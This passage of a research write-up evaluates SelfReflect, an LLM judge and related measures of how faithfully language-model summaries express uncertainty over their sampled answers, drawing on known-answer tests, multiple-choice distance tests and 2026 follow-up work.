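| Detailed | Shortened | 93.1% | 59.9% | 65.6% |
| Likelihoods in words | Majority answer only | 85.3% | 19.4% | 11.0% |
| Likelihoods in words | Answers joined by "or" | 72.8% | 34.6% | 44.0% |
| Percentages | Answers joined by "or" | 80.1% | 35.1% | 36.6% |

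SelfReflect beats the other automatic measures by a wide margin on everything except plainly bad summaries. It is weakest on likelihoods. When these were expressed in words, it ranked the wrong text first or scored both texts the same in about one pair in four.

The LLM judge's low figures may partly reflect ties rather than a preference for worse summaries. A judge that scores from 0 to 10 will often give both texts the same number, which counts as a failure because the good summary didn't score higher. Kirchhof and colleagues don't report how many ties there were. If most failures were ties, a finer scale or a direct choice between the two texts might improve the judge considerably.

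The results also depend on the questions. SelfReflect ranked good summaries above almost-good ones 98.7% of the time on Natural Questions, but only 87.9% on TriviaQA, the question set used in the user study. Its agreement with raters might therefore have been higher on other questions.

Kirchhof and colleagues call the score robust to the choice of predictor, which is true for bad summaries but not for likelihoods. Every predictor in their main comparison detected bad summaries almost perfectly. But when Qwen2.5 7B Instruct answered Natural Questions, the score ranked likelihood words above the "or" version 74% of the time with that same model as the predictor and 48% with Llama 3.1 8B. They chose a Qwen predictor partly because it did well on likelihoods in these tests, so the results in the table may be slightly too favorable.

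Repeating the test with human-written summaries of answers to other questions gave reassuring results. SelfReflect ranked good summaries above almost-good ones in 94.6% of 334 pairs, and summaries that used likelihood words above those that listed answers with "or" in 93.1%. However, the 93.1% appears to come from only 29 pairs, so the true rate could easily be ten points lower.

A measure can do well on known-answer tests but agree poorly with human ratings. In one variant of SelfReflect, the predictor judges whether candidate words fit the gap instead of predicting the missing word. This variant beat the standard score at ranking likelihood words above the majority answer (88.0%) and percentages above "or" lists (86.4%). But its overall alpha with the raters' majority was −0.032, and it ranked good summaries above bad ones only 65% of the time. Someone who tested only on likelihoods would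 have chosen this variant, even though it often scores altered facts higher.

Known-answer tests can show that a measure detects a particular fault, and careless raters can't affect the result. But the tests can't show how much that fault matters to readers, or whether the measure weighs several faults in one text as people would. The user study is better evidence on the latter question because it used real model outputs with mixed faults. However, none of its pairs differed only in likelihoods, so there is no human result to compare with the 72.8%.

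### Multiple-choice questions

For multiple-choice questions, researchers can calculate the correct distance directly. Kirchhof and colleagues had Gemma 3 12B and Qwen2.5 7B Instruct answer four-option MMLU questions and counted how often each model chose each option. They then made summaries that gave accurate percentages, gave random percentages, were overconfident, or mentioned only the most likely answer. If a model chose C 54% of the time, B 32% and A 14%, a summary that mentions only C has a distance of 0.46 from the true shares, and one with accurate percentages has a distance of 0.

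They tested how well each automatic measure ranked the summaries by this distance. The rank correlation, calculated for each question and then averaged, was 0.76 for the LLM judge and 0.65 for SelfReflect, where 1 is a perfect ranking.

| Rank correlation | SelfReflect | LLM judge |
|---|---|---|
| Per question, both models | 0.65 | 0.76 |
| Per question, Gemma | 0.66 | 0.80 |
| Per question, Qwen | 0.56 | 0.56 |
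| Averages over all questions, Gemma | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Averages over all questions, Qwen | 0.93 | 0.72 |

The judge's lead comes entirely from Gemma's answers. The combined figures are much closer to Gemma's than to Qwen's, and Qwen's intervals are wider, so fewer of Qwen's questions may have been usable.

The judge may have done well here because the summaries contained percentages that it could compare with counts of a single letter. Likelihood words don't allow such a direct comparison. The judge also did badly when it had to rank percentages above "or" lists of free-form answers, so percentages alone don't explain its success.

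Kirchhof and colleagues emphasise the averages because they designed the score to compare methods over many questions. Both measures reach a perfect 1.00 when the two models are combined, but this only requires ranking the averages for a few kinds of summary correctly. With four kinds, random guessing would get the order right one time in 24. Averaging also removes only random errors. If a measure consistently scores detail too highly, for example, averaging over 1,000 questions won't correct it.

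This test gives an objective standard for numerical likelihoods, unlike the user study and the other known-answer tests. It doesn't cover supporting details or the problem of deciding which answers are the same, both of which make free-form summaries hard to judge.

### Other measures in 2026

Work published in 2026 still uses cMFG, the claim-by-claim measure that averages faithfulness over confidence levels. Yona and colleagues report that leading models typically score between 0.5 and 0.7, no better than a model could score by adding "probably" to every answer. *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* excludes questions that a model declines to answer. This makes refusals less of a problem, but the score then covers only the questions the model answers.

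*Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* measures how confident a response sounds with a distribution of readers' impressions instead of a single number. Two responses can sound equally confident on average even though readers agree closely about one and hardly at all about the other, and a distribution shows this difference. The paper compares the impressions with correctness, but researchers could instead compare them with the share of sampled answers that are consistent, which would show how many readers a hedge misleads.

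In *Reaching Beyond the Mode*, Puri, Damani and colleagues (2026) train models to list several candidate answers in one response, ideally with a confidence for each. Once someone had decided which answers were the same, software could compare such a list with counts of the model's sampled answers, possibly without a predictor or an LLM judge to interpret the stated uncertainty.

Even a perfectly faithful list would not match a finite sample exactly. If a model states 70% and 30%, and these are the true shares, the shares in ten sampled answers will differ from the stated ones by 0.11 on average, and in fifty by 0.05. *Sample What You Say* (Arabi, Smith and Yadav, 2026) tested whether models could sample from a distribution described in the prompt. It corrected for this sampling error by subtracting the distance expected from a perfect sampler with the same number of draws.

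A similar baseline would make SelfReflect scores easier to interpret. Researchers could replace the summary with a second batch of 50 sampled answers and calculate the score as usual. The result would estimate the best score a summary could realistically get. Researchers could then see how much of the detailed Nobel summary's 78 comes from missing information and how much from noise.
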